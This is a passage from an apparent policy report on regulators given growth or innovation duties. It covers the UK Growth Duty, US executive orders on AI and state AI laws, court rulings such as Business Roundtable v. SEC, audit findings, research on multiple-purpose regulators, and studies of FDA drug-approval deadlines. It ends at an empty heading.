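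The letter cites no legal power, so a regulator could in principle ignore it, but ministers appoint the heads of many regulators and can ask them difficult questions. Since 2025, ministers have had to review the performance of 16 key regulators twice a year, and they had completed nine of these reviews by October 2025. The government also publishes the key regulators' performance against their authorisation targets, and Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports plans for a public dashboard where businesses can monitor them. Approval times are easy to publish every quarter, but the mistake of approving a dangerous product may take years to appear in any figures.

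### Removing the competition authority's chair

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers and investigates companies that abuse their market power. Parliament told the CMA to promote competition for the benefit of consumers, and the Growth Duty doesn't cover it. On 16 January 2025, according to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, ministers told a meeting of regulators that growth was the government's "absolute top priority". Five days later, the government pushed out the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, and made Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, interim chair. Jonathan Reynolds, then business secretary, said he wanted regulators to make pro-business decisions.

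In May 2025 the UK government gave the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) a strategic steer that described growth as the government's overriding priority. The government wanted the CMA to act quickly, predictably and proportionately, and to avoid duplicating the work of foreign authorities on international deals. The steer doesn't override the CMA's statutory duty, and Parliament didn't vote on it.

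It is hard to tell how much the removal changed. The CMA became more willing to approve mergers in return for promises about how companies would behave, but it had already let Vodafone and Three merge on such terms in December 2024, before Starmer's letter. In March 2025 it decided it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under merger law. Some campaigners suspected political pressure, but under Bokkerink the CMA had reached the same conclusion about Amazon's and Google's investments in the AI company Anthropic. In October 2025, under Gurr, it gave Google a special legal status in online search that lets the CMA impose rules on the company, including on its AI-written summaries.

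The removal may have had more effect on the heads of other regulators, who now knew they could lose their jobs for resisting the growth agenda. Bates Wells thinks the government is relying on political pressure and on "placing senior personnel in the spotlight" because strengthening the Growth Duty would take an act of Parliament. Ministers at least say what they want in a steer, but after a sacking other regulators have to guess how much protection they should give up. The Lords committee wanted much clearer instructions.

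The case is an imperfect guide to safety regulation. Few people blame a minister for a merger that raises prices slightly, but a minister who dismissed the head of the Health and Safety Executive for being too cautious would face serious blame after the next factory explosion.

### American orders on AI

An American president can use executive orders to direct federal agencies wherever the law leaves them a choice. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and required officials to identify everything done under Biden's order that conflicted with that aim and suspend,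 revise or rescind it. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it, so the reporting duty ended less than 15 months after Biden created it.

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute's mandate had never been written into law, so he could change its emphasis without Congress's permission. The centre still tests models for security risks.

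In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, to review its past orders and seek to cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. One order barred the company Rytr from selling an AI tool that buyers could use to write fake customer reviews. The FTC cancelled that order in December 2025, citing the plan, although the consumer protection statute had not changed since it brought the case in 2024. But the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the case at the time, so he might well have dropped it without the plan.

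Presidential instructions can also move towards safety. Trump had cancelled Biden's reporting duty, but his June 2026 order set up voluntary examination of advanced models. Both orders are easy to reverse.

### The order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order aimed at state AI laws. He wanted a "minimally burdensome" national policy and argued that 50 different sets of rules would hold back American companies, especially start-ups. The order criticises Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, on the grounds that it might force models to give false answers.

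A president can't cancel a state law. The Constitution lets federal law override it, but only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress has given it, can make the federal law. Trump therefore told officials to use whatever powers they had, and each of these has a legal weakness:

| Who | Instruction | Legal weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court | Judges decide whether a state law is valid |
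| Commerce secretary | List "onerous" state laws within 90 days | A list doesn't change any law |
| Commerce secretary | Deny listed states part of a $42 billion broadband fund | Congress created the fund in 2021 without any condition about AI laws |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure standard that overrides state ones | Its powers cover communications, and AI models may fall outside them |
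| FTC | Explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers | A policy statement doesn't bind judges |
| White House advisers | Draft a law for Congress that overrides state laws | Congress has to pass it |

The proposed law was not supposed to override state laws on child safety, most rules on building data centres, or a state's own purchase and use of AI.

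The attorney general set up the task force in January 2026. In March the White House published its recommendations to Congress, which included overriding state laws that place undue burdens on AI developers. Later that year, members of Congress introduced the preemption bills described above, none of which has passed.

In April 2026 xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued to block Colorado's law, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it pushed companies to adjust results by race and sex. In May Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The administration was partly responsible for the change, but Colorado's governor had asked for changes when he signed the original in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it in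 August 2025, months before Trump's order.

Other states went ahead with their laws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on the most advanced models about a week after the order, and California's SB 53 took effect on schedule in January 2026. Both laws are harder to challenge than Colorado's because they mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. But the order also targets state laws that compel disclosure in ways that violate free speech, so SB 53 could still face a challenge on that ground.

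The threat could matter more in states that haven't yet passed an AI law. A legislator in a poor rural state may decide that a bill isn't worth risking a lawsuit or the loss of broadband money, even if the state would probably win in court. Nobody can count these decisions, because the bills are never introduced.

### What British courts require

When the law requires officials to "have regard" to a matter, English judges expect them to consider it properly, with enough information, before they decide. The officials choose how much weight to give it, as long as their choice is reasonable.

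Many of the leading cases concern the equality duty, under which public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In a 2008 case about post office closures, the High Court held that officials must approach the duty in substance, with rigour and an open mind, and not as a box to tick. In *Bracking* (2013) the Court of Appeal cancelled the government's decision to close a fund that helped severely disabled people live at home, because officials hadn't given the minister a clear enough picture of how closure would affect them. The government then carried out a fuller assessment, decided again to close the fund, and won the court challenge that followed.

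A 2020 case about Heathrow Airport tested wording almost identical to the Growth Duty's. When the transport secretary adopted a policy supporting a third runway, he had to have regard to "the desirability of" mitigating climate change. Campaigners argued he hadn't properly considered the Paris climate agreement. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the challenge. The minister had considered Britain's own climate targets, and it was up to him to decide whether the agreement called for anything more.

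Parliament can give a have-regard duty more weight by adding the word "special". Planning authorities must have "special regard" to the desirability of preserving listed buildings and their settings. In 2014 the Court of Appeal held that this required them to give preservation "considerable importance and weight", and it refused to restore planning permission for four wind turbines near an unfinished Elizabethan house in Northamptonshire. If the Regulating for Growth Bill requires "special regard" to growth, companies could cite this case against a safety regulator, so the wording of the clause could matter more than the government's promises about it.

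The existing Growth Duty doesn't seem to have changed the outcome of any court case. Bates Wells found only one significant reported judgment on it, the 2020 Inclusion Housing case, where it made no difference. Inclusion leased homes for disabled people from investment funds on contracts of 20 years or more, and the regulator thought a change in housing benefit could leave Inclusion unable to pay the rent. Inclusion stressed how fast it was growing, and the regulator's barrister replied that growth was good "but not at any cost", according to Social Housing's *Lease-based provider tells High Court leased assets ‘never in sector’*.

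In the Inclusion Housing judgment, the judge read the Growth Duty narrowly, describing its main purpose as reminding regulators that excessive regulation can stifle growth and that they should do no more than necessary. A regulator that thinks its action is necessary in the public interest has more or less met that standard. Inclusion's argument under a stronger duty, to be proportionate, also failed, because the judge deferred to the regulator's expertise. A bank that sued the PRA over its secondary objective would therefore probably struggle too.

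Even a proven breach may not change the outcome. Since 2015, judges have normally had to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the result would have been much the same without the mistake. In a 2025 Court of Appeal case, a minister had broken the law by publishing a statement on energy standards for new homes without first having due regard to the government's environmental principles. Francis Taylor Building's *Environmental principles in the Court of Appeal* explains that the court still granted no remedy because officials had assessed the policy afterwards, the main reasoning was already in an earlier assessment, and the statement hadn't materially changed.

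Having many duties also protects regulators in court. According to Long Finance, former chief executives of both Ofwat and Ofgem said privately that their many duties let them do effectively whatever they wanted.

### Business Roundtable v. SEC

American judges have enforced a similar duty much more strictly. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, adopted a rule that made it easier for shareholders to replace company directors. A shareholder or group that had held at least 3% of a company for three years could put its own candidates on the company's ballot. Previously, such investors usually had to pay to send out their own ballots. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, and the US Chamber of Commerce sued.

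Congress told the SEC to "consider", in addition to protecting investors, whether a rule would promote "efficiency, competition, and capital formation". On paper this is a have-regard duty, and it doesn't mention comparing costs with benefits. But in 2011 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down an SEC rule because the agency had analysed its economic effects badly.

The judges' criticisms were specific:

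- The SEC hadn't tried hard enough to estimate what companies would spend on opposing shareholders' candidates, or explained why it couldn't.
- It had relied too heavily on weak evidence that directors nominated by shareholders improve a company's performance.
- It had dismissed the worry that unions and public pension funds would use the rule as leverage for aims of their own.
- It had assumed that shareholders would use the rule often when it counted the benefits, but not when it counted the costs.

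The last of these was a real error, of the kind that critics of the California Privacy Protection Agency complained about. The others are more debatable. Critics of the ruling say that the judges replaced the SEC's view of the research with their own, and turned a duty to consider into something close to a cost-benefit test.

The SEC didn't appeal or reissue the rule, but it let shareholders propose the same right at individual companies, and most of the biggest ones adopted it within a decade. The ruling is still influential. In 2023 another appeals court struck down an SEC rule on disclosing share buybacks, partly for poor economic analysis.

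The British and American duties have similar wording, so the difference must come mostly from the surrounding law. American agencies must publish a proposed rule, respond to important comments and justify the final version from the evidence on record. Courts can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which lets judges examine the reasoning in detail. If an American AI regulator had to "consider innovation", an AI company could search the regulator's estimates of lost sales, delayed products and abandoned research for the same kinds of mistake.

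Rules against rare disasters would be the most vulnerable in court. The SEC could at least study past elections of directors, whereas an AI regulator would have to estimate a test's effect on something that has never happened. But judges don't always insist on figures. In 2014 the same Washington court accepted the economic analysis behind an SEC rule that required companies to disclose whether their minerals were funding armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The SEC said it couldn't measure the benefits, but Congress had ordered the rule and so had already decided it was worthwhile. (The judges struck down another part of the rule for violating companies' freedom of speech.) An AI testing rule ordered by Congress would therefore be safer in court than one a regulator had devised itself.

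### Who can sue

Suppose a regulator scraps a testing rule for a chatbot with ten million users, and this raises each user's yearly risk of serious injury by one in 100,000. About 100 more people will be seriously injured every year, but nobody knows in advance who. If the regulator had kept the rule, the chatbot's maker would have known exactly how much it was paying to comply.

This difference matters in American courts because someone who sues must have suffered a concrete injury or be about to suffer one. A company that has to obey a rule can nearly always meet this test. In 2024 the Supreme Court considered a challenge to the FDA's decision to loosen its safety conditions on mifepristone, an abortion drug. The justices unanimously dismissed it without deciding whether the conditions were strict enough, because the doctors who had sued didn't prescribe the drug and the FDA wasn't requiring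 them to do anything.

After faulty tyres caused a series of fatal crashes, Congress ordered car makers to fit a warning system for low tyre pressure. The vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, at first planned to require a system that could detect low pressure in all four tyres. OIRA, the White House office that reviews rules, sent the draft back and asked NHTSA to consider a cheaper system. The final rule let manufacturers choose one that could miss low pressure in several tyres at once. Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the rule, and in 2003 an appeals court struck down the cheaper option, partly because it didn't do what Congress had asked for. The group later lost a case over the same device.

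Public Citizen thought the replacement rule was still too weak and sued again, in a different court. This time the judges asked for evidence that the rule substantially increased the risk of injury to Public Citizen's members, and that the resulting risk was itself substantial. In 2008 they dismissed the case because Public Citizen's statistics didn't prove this. The users of the hypothetical chatbot would find it even harder to prove, since their risk rises by only one in 100,000.

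It is also harder to challenge a regulator for failing to act than for acting. American judges generally won't review an agency's choice not to enforce a rule in a particular case. They will review a refusal to write a new rule, but with great deference. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court found the EPA's reasons for not regulating greenhouse gases from cars inadequate, but that case was brought by a state that could show it was losing coastline.

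British courts are more open to campaigners. A charity with a serious interest in the subject can often sue in its own name, without finding an injured member. Money is the larger obstacle, because the loser normally pays much of the winner's legal costs. Someone who wants a compulsory safety test for advanced AI models also has no regulator's decision to challenge, because ministers have chosen not to legislate and judges won't order Parliament to pass a law.

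In Britain, companies can challenge a regulator's decision more easily than the people who complain about them. If the Information Commissioner fines a company, it can appeal to a tribunal that looks at the case afresh, as the facial recognition company Clearview AI did after a £7.5 million fine in 2022. Complainants who think the result is too lenient can't appeal in this way. In 2023, in a case brought by Ben Delo, the Court of Appeal held that the Commissioner can decide how far to investigate a complaint and needn't rule on whether the company broke the law.

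Companies don't always use these advantages, since few want to annoy a regulator they deal with every week. But trade associations such as the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce could sue the SEC without any individual company having to put its name to the case. People who may be harmed by weak AI rules rarely have an association of that size.

### What the auditors found

Lawsuits concern one decision at a time, but Britain's National Audit Office looked at the Growth Duty as a whole. Its January 2026 report gives little reason to think anyone was enforcing the duty. In 2016 Parliament gave ministers the power to make regulators publish yearly reports on what they had done about growth, but ministers have never used it. From 2017 to 2023 the business department didn't monitor the duty. In 2024 it asked regulators to report voluntarily, and 18 of about 60 replied.

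The department had no agreed list of the regulators involved. It gave the auditors 62 names, but ten of these regulators replied that the duty didn't apply to them, and another no longer existed. The department accepted that two of the ten were right, which left eight in dispute.

The Inclusion Housing judgment helps explain the confusion. The government had listed the Regulator of Social Housing's predecessor as subject to the duty, but never the regulator itself. The judge thought the duty had passed to the regulator along with its predecessor's functions. Finding out whether a regulator is covered therefore means tracing each of its functions through every reorganisation. Individual functions can also fall outside the duty. Bates Wells lists Ofcom as covered except for its online safety work, which would exclude the part of Ofcom's work that matters most for AI.

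The auditors received survey replies from 56 regulators, of which 40 (71%) said they were doing something differently because of the Growth Duty. Their answers about what they had changed are more informative:

| Change | Share of the 40 | Number of regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed the duty at board level | 60% | 24 |
| Changed governance arrangements | 38% | 15 |
| Changed decision-making criteria or internal reporting | 35% | 14 |
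| Trained staff | 35% | 14 |
| Reported publicly on the duty | 33% | 13 |
| Changed regulatory decisions | 13% | 5 |
| Stopped an activity | 8% | 3 |

Only five regulators, less than a tenth of those that replied, said that the duty had changed their regulatory decisions. The true number could be higher, since the duty presumably affected some decisions without anyone recording it. It could also be lower, because regulators were reporting their own compliance to the National Audit Office, which didn't check their answers. The survey also doesn't show whether the five had sped up approvals, dropped useless paperwork or accepted more danger.

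Ofgem reported the largest effect of any regulator, saying the duty had contributed to its decision to bring forward £28 billion of investment in the electricity network. The decision is useful for data centres but doesn't weaken any safety rule. When the auditors asked what limited their work on growth, regulators mostly named money and other legislation. Until 2025, for example, each new food that needed approval also needed its own legislation before anyone could sell it.

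The National Audit Office couldn't say whether the Growth Duty had affected growth, because the government had no data to test this. Nearly half of the regulators didn't know how their own department defined growth. Regulators appeared before parliamentary select committees 1,084 times between 2013 and 2025, but only four hearings mentioned the Growth Duty.

The National Audit Office's most important criticism was that the Treasury and the business department hadn't asked other departments to state how much risk they would accept. In its example, if the FCA relaxes its rules on who can afford a mortgage, more people will buy homes but more will also lose them. Similarly, if ministers don't say how much risk they accept from medical AI, the regulator's officials have to decide how many missed tumours to tolerate in return for faster scans.

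The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines public spending, followed the audit with its own report, also called *Regulating for growth*, in June 2026. Departments had completed only three of the 16 policy statements meant to guide the key regulators. The Treasury still hadn't told regulators how to balance growth against their other duties. Both departments defined growth as an increase in GDP, the total output of the economy, but couldn't explain to the MPs how regulation would produce it or by when.

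In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*, the government accepted most of the recommendations. It pointed to the Growth Goals that ministers had set for key regulators, and said that the steers in the Regulating for Growth Bill would help regulators to judge their approach to risk, "particularly in managing trade-offs". This goes further than its earlier descriptions of the steers, which were about defining growth. If ministers use the steers to say how much risk is acceptable, they will be doing what Willetts, McLean and the Lords committee all asked for. But the government also cited the "success" of the financial regulators' secondary objective as the model for the new duty, despite the Lords report criticising that objective.

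HM Treasury rejected one of the MPs' recommendations outright. The MPs wanted the government to publish how much each department expected new laws to increase administrative costs, and to give departments individual targets if the programme to cut these costs fell behind. The government replied that it already monitored such costs and preferred one shared target. The committee wrote to the business department about this again in October 2026, according to Parliament's record of the inquiry.

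Kingman and Vadera propose a much stronger enforcer, a new Better Regulation Executive at the centre of government, with an external chair, to impose discipline on the costs of regulation. They accept that good regulation is necessary and can help innovation. But unless this body also had to examine what a rule prevents, it would have the same main weakness as their proposed cap on regulatory costs.

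## What other industries show about regulators with competing aims

Britain's Growth Duty is less than ten years old, but other industries have a longer record of regulators with competing aims. Governments have often told one agency, known as a multiple-purpose regulator, to regulate an industry and also to promote it, collect its taxes or run some other programme. The second task usually comes with its own staff, budget and targets, so the agency's aims are more sharply divided than those of a safety regulator with an innovation duty. These cases probably exaggerate the effect of a duty to consider growth.

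### Four regulators that lost a promoting role

| Regulator | Its other role | What went wrong | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Commission | Promoting nuclear power | Years of complaints that its safety programmes were too weak | Congress split it in 1974 into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an energy research agency |
| US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Promoting air travel | A ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people | Congress took promotion out of its aims that October |
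| US Minerals Management Service (MMS) | Leasing the seabed to oil companies and collecting their royalties | The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill | The Interior Department had replaced it with three agencies by October 2011 |
| Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency | Part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power | Reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 | A new Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry, opened in September 2012 |

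Politicians gave much the same reason for the reforms in nuclear power and offshore oil, as Carrigan (2012) recounts in *Structured to Fail?*. They argued that officials who are supposed to help an industry grow will go easy on it.

The FAA's reform changed the least. Congress made safety the agency's highest priority but left it the task of "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics". The negotiators who settled the text said they wanted to remove a public impression of conflict, not to change how the FAA worked. Pressure to help the industry continued after the reform. When two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, the FAA had been letting Boeing's employees do much of the safety checking on its behalf. Congress had pressed it to delegate more, most recently in a law passed in the month of the first crash.

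The nuclear split had a similar weakness. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential inquiry concluded that some of the old promotional attitude survived at the NRC, which had taken over the previous commission's regulatory staff.

Japan offers better evidence for separation. In November 2024 the new authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it. This was its first refusal under the rules written after Fukushima. But almost any regulator would have become stricter after three reactors melted down, so the refusal doesn't show how much the move to another ministry contributed.

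Disasters are also a biased sample, because nobody holds hearings on the many multiple-purpose regulators whose industries have had no catastrophe. In Carrigan's data on American agencies from 2002 to 2008, 38 of the 49 agencies that regulated something also did something else. If disasters struck regulators at random, nearly four in five would happen under a multiple-purpose regulator, and three in a row would do so almost half the time. The famous cases are therefore very weak evidence of whether the second role made a disaster more likely.

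### Performance scores for 144 agencies

Carrigan ran a broader test using ratings that President George W. Bush's budget office gave to nearly every federal programme. Examiners scored each programme on purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results score, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how far the programme met its goals. He matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and averaged the scores within each agency, giving more weight to programmes that spent more.

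He counted an agency as a multiple-purpose regulator if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind. He also used a government survey that asked staff whether they knew how their work related to the agency's goals.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-purpose regulators | 38 | 47.9 | 29% |
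| Agencies that only regulate | 11 | 63.3 | 32% |
| Agencies that don't regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32% |

Multiple-purpose regulators scored 24% below agencies that only regulate and 15% below agencies that don't regulate at all. A Cato Institute review of Carrigan's later book gives the gaps as 32% and 17%, but those figures are how much higher the other two groups scored. Cato is a libertarian think tank. The comparison with agencies that only regulate is shaky because there were only 11 of them and their scores varied widely.

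Bush's officials seem to have favoured some agencies. Those with a conservative reputation scored better, by about 11 points for a difference in reputation as large as that between the Labor Department and the Interior Department. But the gap for multiple-purpose regulators was still about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for political reputation and funding, and it was the same size when he compared agencies within a single department.

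Both the regulatory and the other work of these agencies seem to suffer. Their regulatory programmes scored 49.0 and their other programmes scored 48.2. The usual explanation is that a second task crowds out the safety work, but then the regulatory programmes should have scored lower. Agencies that spent a larger share of their money on regulation did no better or worse than those that spent less.

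Mixing tasks doesn't generally harm performance, either. Carrigan repeated the test for agencies that combined grants, loans, research or large purchases with other work, and found no significant loss of performance. The exception was agencies whose own employees deliver a service directly to the public. They scored about 11 points lower if they also ran other kinds of programme.

One possible cause is that staff at multiple-purpose regulators were slightly less likely to understand how their work fitted the agency's goals. Agencies whose staff understood this better got higher scores, but most of the gap was still unexplained after Carrigan accounted for staff understanding.

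The scores measure whether an agency met goals it had set for itself with the budget office's approval. They don't measure how much its rules demand or how firmly they bind. A regulator that aimed to inspect every drilling rig once a year could score well even if its inspections were weak, while a strict regulator could score badly because its targets were ambitious. The Cato review likewise points out that a heavy-handed regulator that efficiently ruined an industry might score well.

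The scores also don't show that splitting an agency would improve it. Governments may combine tasks where the work is hardest, in which case two separate agencies would also struggle. Carrigan points out that if bad performance leads to break-ups, some of the worst multiple-purpose regulators would have dropped out of the data, making the gap look smaller than it is. That is correct, but the gap could still come from the difficulty of the tasks.

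### Why the Minerals Management Service went easy on oil companies

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which the Obama administration broke up after the Gulf oil spill, was itself the product of a reform. Before 1982, the US Geological Survey did a poor job of collecting oil royalties alongside its scientific work. It also shared responsibility for offshore drilling with another agency, and the two failed to coordinate. Interior Secretary James Watt created the MMS to fix both problems, and the government's auditors and *Time* magazine approved.

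Carrigan studied the agency's history up to the spill, including decades of congressional hearings and budgets, and concluded that royalty collection did little to weaken safety oversight. Critics had said that officials who collected money from oil companies would not want to restrict drilling, which Carrigan found only partly right. The royalty collectors and the offshore regulators were separate groups, the first based mostly in Colorado and the second mostly in Louisiana.

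At the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the staff who leased the seabed worked closely with those who regulated drilling. Carrigan accepts that this made it possible to sacrifice safety for development, but attributes the choice mainly to politicians and the public. In the mid-1990s Congress came close to abolishing the MMS, and the agency needed to show its value. A 1995 law then cut royalties on deep-water wells to encourage drilling, and both leasing and revenue grew. In 2009, for the first time in 25 years of asking, Gallup found that most Americans would put economic growth ahead of the environment. Three weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, Obama proposed opening more of the coast to drilling.

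This is a persuasive account of why regulation was lax, but it doesn't rule out the dual role as a cause. Congress could press the MMS to lease more because leasing was the agency's job. Pressuring an agency responsible only for safety would have been less useful, though politicians could still have cut its budget. Some of the laxity also had a simpler cause than the agency's mandate. In May 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that inspectors in Louisiana had accepted hunting trips and football tickets from companies they regulated.

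Carrigan also argues that combined agencies can be worth having even if they perform worse on average. People who decide where to lease the seabed need to know where drilling is dangerous, and regulators need to know what is planned. When one agency does both jobs, the two groups can share this information easily. Separating them inside the agency reduces the conflict but also slows that sharing, so the agency loses some of the benefit that justified combining them. The 2017 book version of *Structured to Fail?* adds that an agency with several missions may be better placed to manage uncertainty that affects all of them.

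After the 2008 financial crisis, defenders of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, argued that supervising banks gave it data it needed to set interest rates and act as lender of last resort. Critics replied that the Federal Reserve might protect struggling banks to hide its own mistakes. In 2010 Congress left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve but created a vice chair to give that work more weight. Congress also moved consumer protection to a new bureau that is formally part of the Federal Reserve but makes its own rules.

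#### Supporting and restraining the same companies

Carrigan returned to the scores in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018). Agencies with more programmes did worse, largely because they were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or companies. Staff at agencies with such conflicts were less sure of their agency's priorities, which helps explain the poor results.

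This finding is the most useful one for designing an AI regulator because it distinguishes between kinds of second task. An agency that regulates companies building powerful AI models and also helps small hospitals buy diagnostic software has two tasks, but it restrains one group and supports another. An agency that both gives grants to model developers and inspects them has the problem Carrigan describes. By this reasoning, a sandbox creates a mild version of the same problem, since the officials who coach a start-up through a trial may later have to fine it. A regulator could give the two jobs to different teams, but it would then lose some of what the coaches learned.

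An innovation duty usually requires a regulator to consider the interests of the same companies it restrains. But the duty doesn't create grant officers with targets to meet, so the conflict should be weaker than in the agencies Carrigan studied. The British plan to make regulators report on how they have prioritised growth would make the two situations more alike.

### American nuclear regulation moves the other way

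Fifty years after Congress took the job of promoting nuclear power away from the nuclear regulator, it partly reversed that decision, following complaints that the NRC had become too cautious. American companies ordered almost no new reactors for three decades from the late 1970s. The NRC's share of the blame is hard to establish, because orders collapsed in 1975, its first year, when growth in electricity demand had slowed. High interest rates, construction overruns and cheap gas also discouraged buyers.

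Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties, and President Biden signed it in July 2024. The act required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its mission statement to say that it would regulate efficiently and not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The act also cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and set a 25-month deadline for decisions on some reactors at existing sites. In January 2025 the NRC adopted a statement that describes protecting the public "by enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology.

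The new mission falls well short of the old role of promoting nuclear power, a job the Energy Department still has. The phrase "unnecessarily limit" resembles the part of the British Growth Duty that asks regulators to act only when needed. A regulator can still keep a limit it thinks necessary.

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 goes much further. He complained that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from remote risks without proper regard for the cost of such caution. He ordered it to:

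- decide on new reactors within 18 months, and on extending the life of old ones within 12
- consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety
- finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026
- reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer

The Trump administration aims to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which gave the other commissioners a reason to comply with the administration.

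The assumption that even very low doses of radiation cause some cancers shows how hard it is to separate scientific judgement from political priorities. Any extra cancers at those doses would be too few to detect among the many that occur anyway. If they don't exist, the NRC could relax some expensive rules without reducing safety, but if they do, nobody will ever be able to identify the victims. Scientists have argued over this for decades, and an order to reconsider the question as part of a drive to build more reactors makes it more convenient to conclude that the extra cancers don't exist.

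A legal minimum for safety limits what the president can do. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure adequate protection of the public. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC can't consider cost when it decides what is adequate, although it can when it requires more than adequate protection. The commissioners still decide what "adequate" means, so they could lower the minimum if they justified the change on safety grounds, much as the FCA can lower its standard for "appropriate" consumer protection.

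Accident records won't show for a long time whether these changes make reactors more dangerous, because serious accidents are so rare that decades could pass without one under either set of rules. Evidence about the deadlines may come sooner, because American drug reviewers have worked under similar ones since 1992.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Complaints about the drug lag led Congress to pass the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Drug companies agreed to pay fees that would let the FDA hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA promised to decide on nine in ten applications within six months for "priority" drugs and within 12 months, later ten, for ordinary ones. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the FDA's $680 million budget for reviewing new drugs. Missing the deadlines could cost the FDA the funds for its staff, a financial risk that a have-regard duty doesn't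 carry.

The FDA's average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked whether reviewers had begun to rush. Of 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004, they compared the 97 approved in the last two months before a deadline with the other 216. In the first group, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or had to carry a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, compared with 3% of the others.

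*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) extended this work. It first tested whether deadlines changed the timing of approvals, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth, and the approval rate then fell to about a twelfth of its peak by the eighth month. There was no such peak before 1992. For ordinary drugs, the peak came at 12 months when that was the deadline, and moved to ten months when the deadline did. This is strong evidence that the deadlines determined when the FDA approved drugs.

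The safety evidence consists of odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 15% of one group of drugs have safety problems and 5% of another do, the odds are 0.15/0.85 = 0.18 and 0.05/0.95 = 0.05, and the odds ratio is about 3.4. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same for both groups.

| What happened to the drug later | Odds ratio, 2008 study | Odds ratio, 2012 study |
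|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Company stopped selling a dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 (could be chance) |

These ratios are imprecise because few drugs leave the market or receive the warning. The 2008 study had 21 such drugs in total, and the plausible range for the withdrawal ratio was 1.3 to 27.8.

#### The FDA's objections

The FDA disputed the data at once. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency couldn't reproduce the results. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official, said that the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, whereas Carpenter's team had found that it approved fewer than a third then. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation, said the FDA wouldn't approve a drug that wasn't ready.

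Carpenter admitted some mistakes, including four or five missed black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected figures of 15% for 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for 226 others. The odds ratio fell from about 5 to about 3.4, so the errors had exaggerated the link but did not account for all of it.

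In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later said that the 2012 study contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. With cleaned data and more controls, they found that the link between time limits and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had a stake in the answer, as Carpenter did in defending his own work.

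Some drugs are harder to judge, and reviewers may argue over them until the deadline. Those drugs would have more problems later even if nobody had rushed. Carpenter and colleagues allowed for the disease, the drug's priority status and how many similar drugs existed, but reviewers see reasons for doubt in the trial data that these variables don't capture. The finding that deadlines make drugs more dangerous is therefore plausible but unsettled, although the evidence that they bunch approvals together is solid.

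#### The December rush

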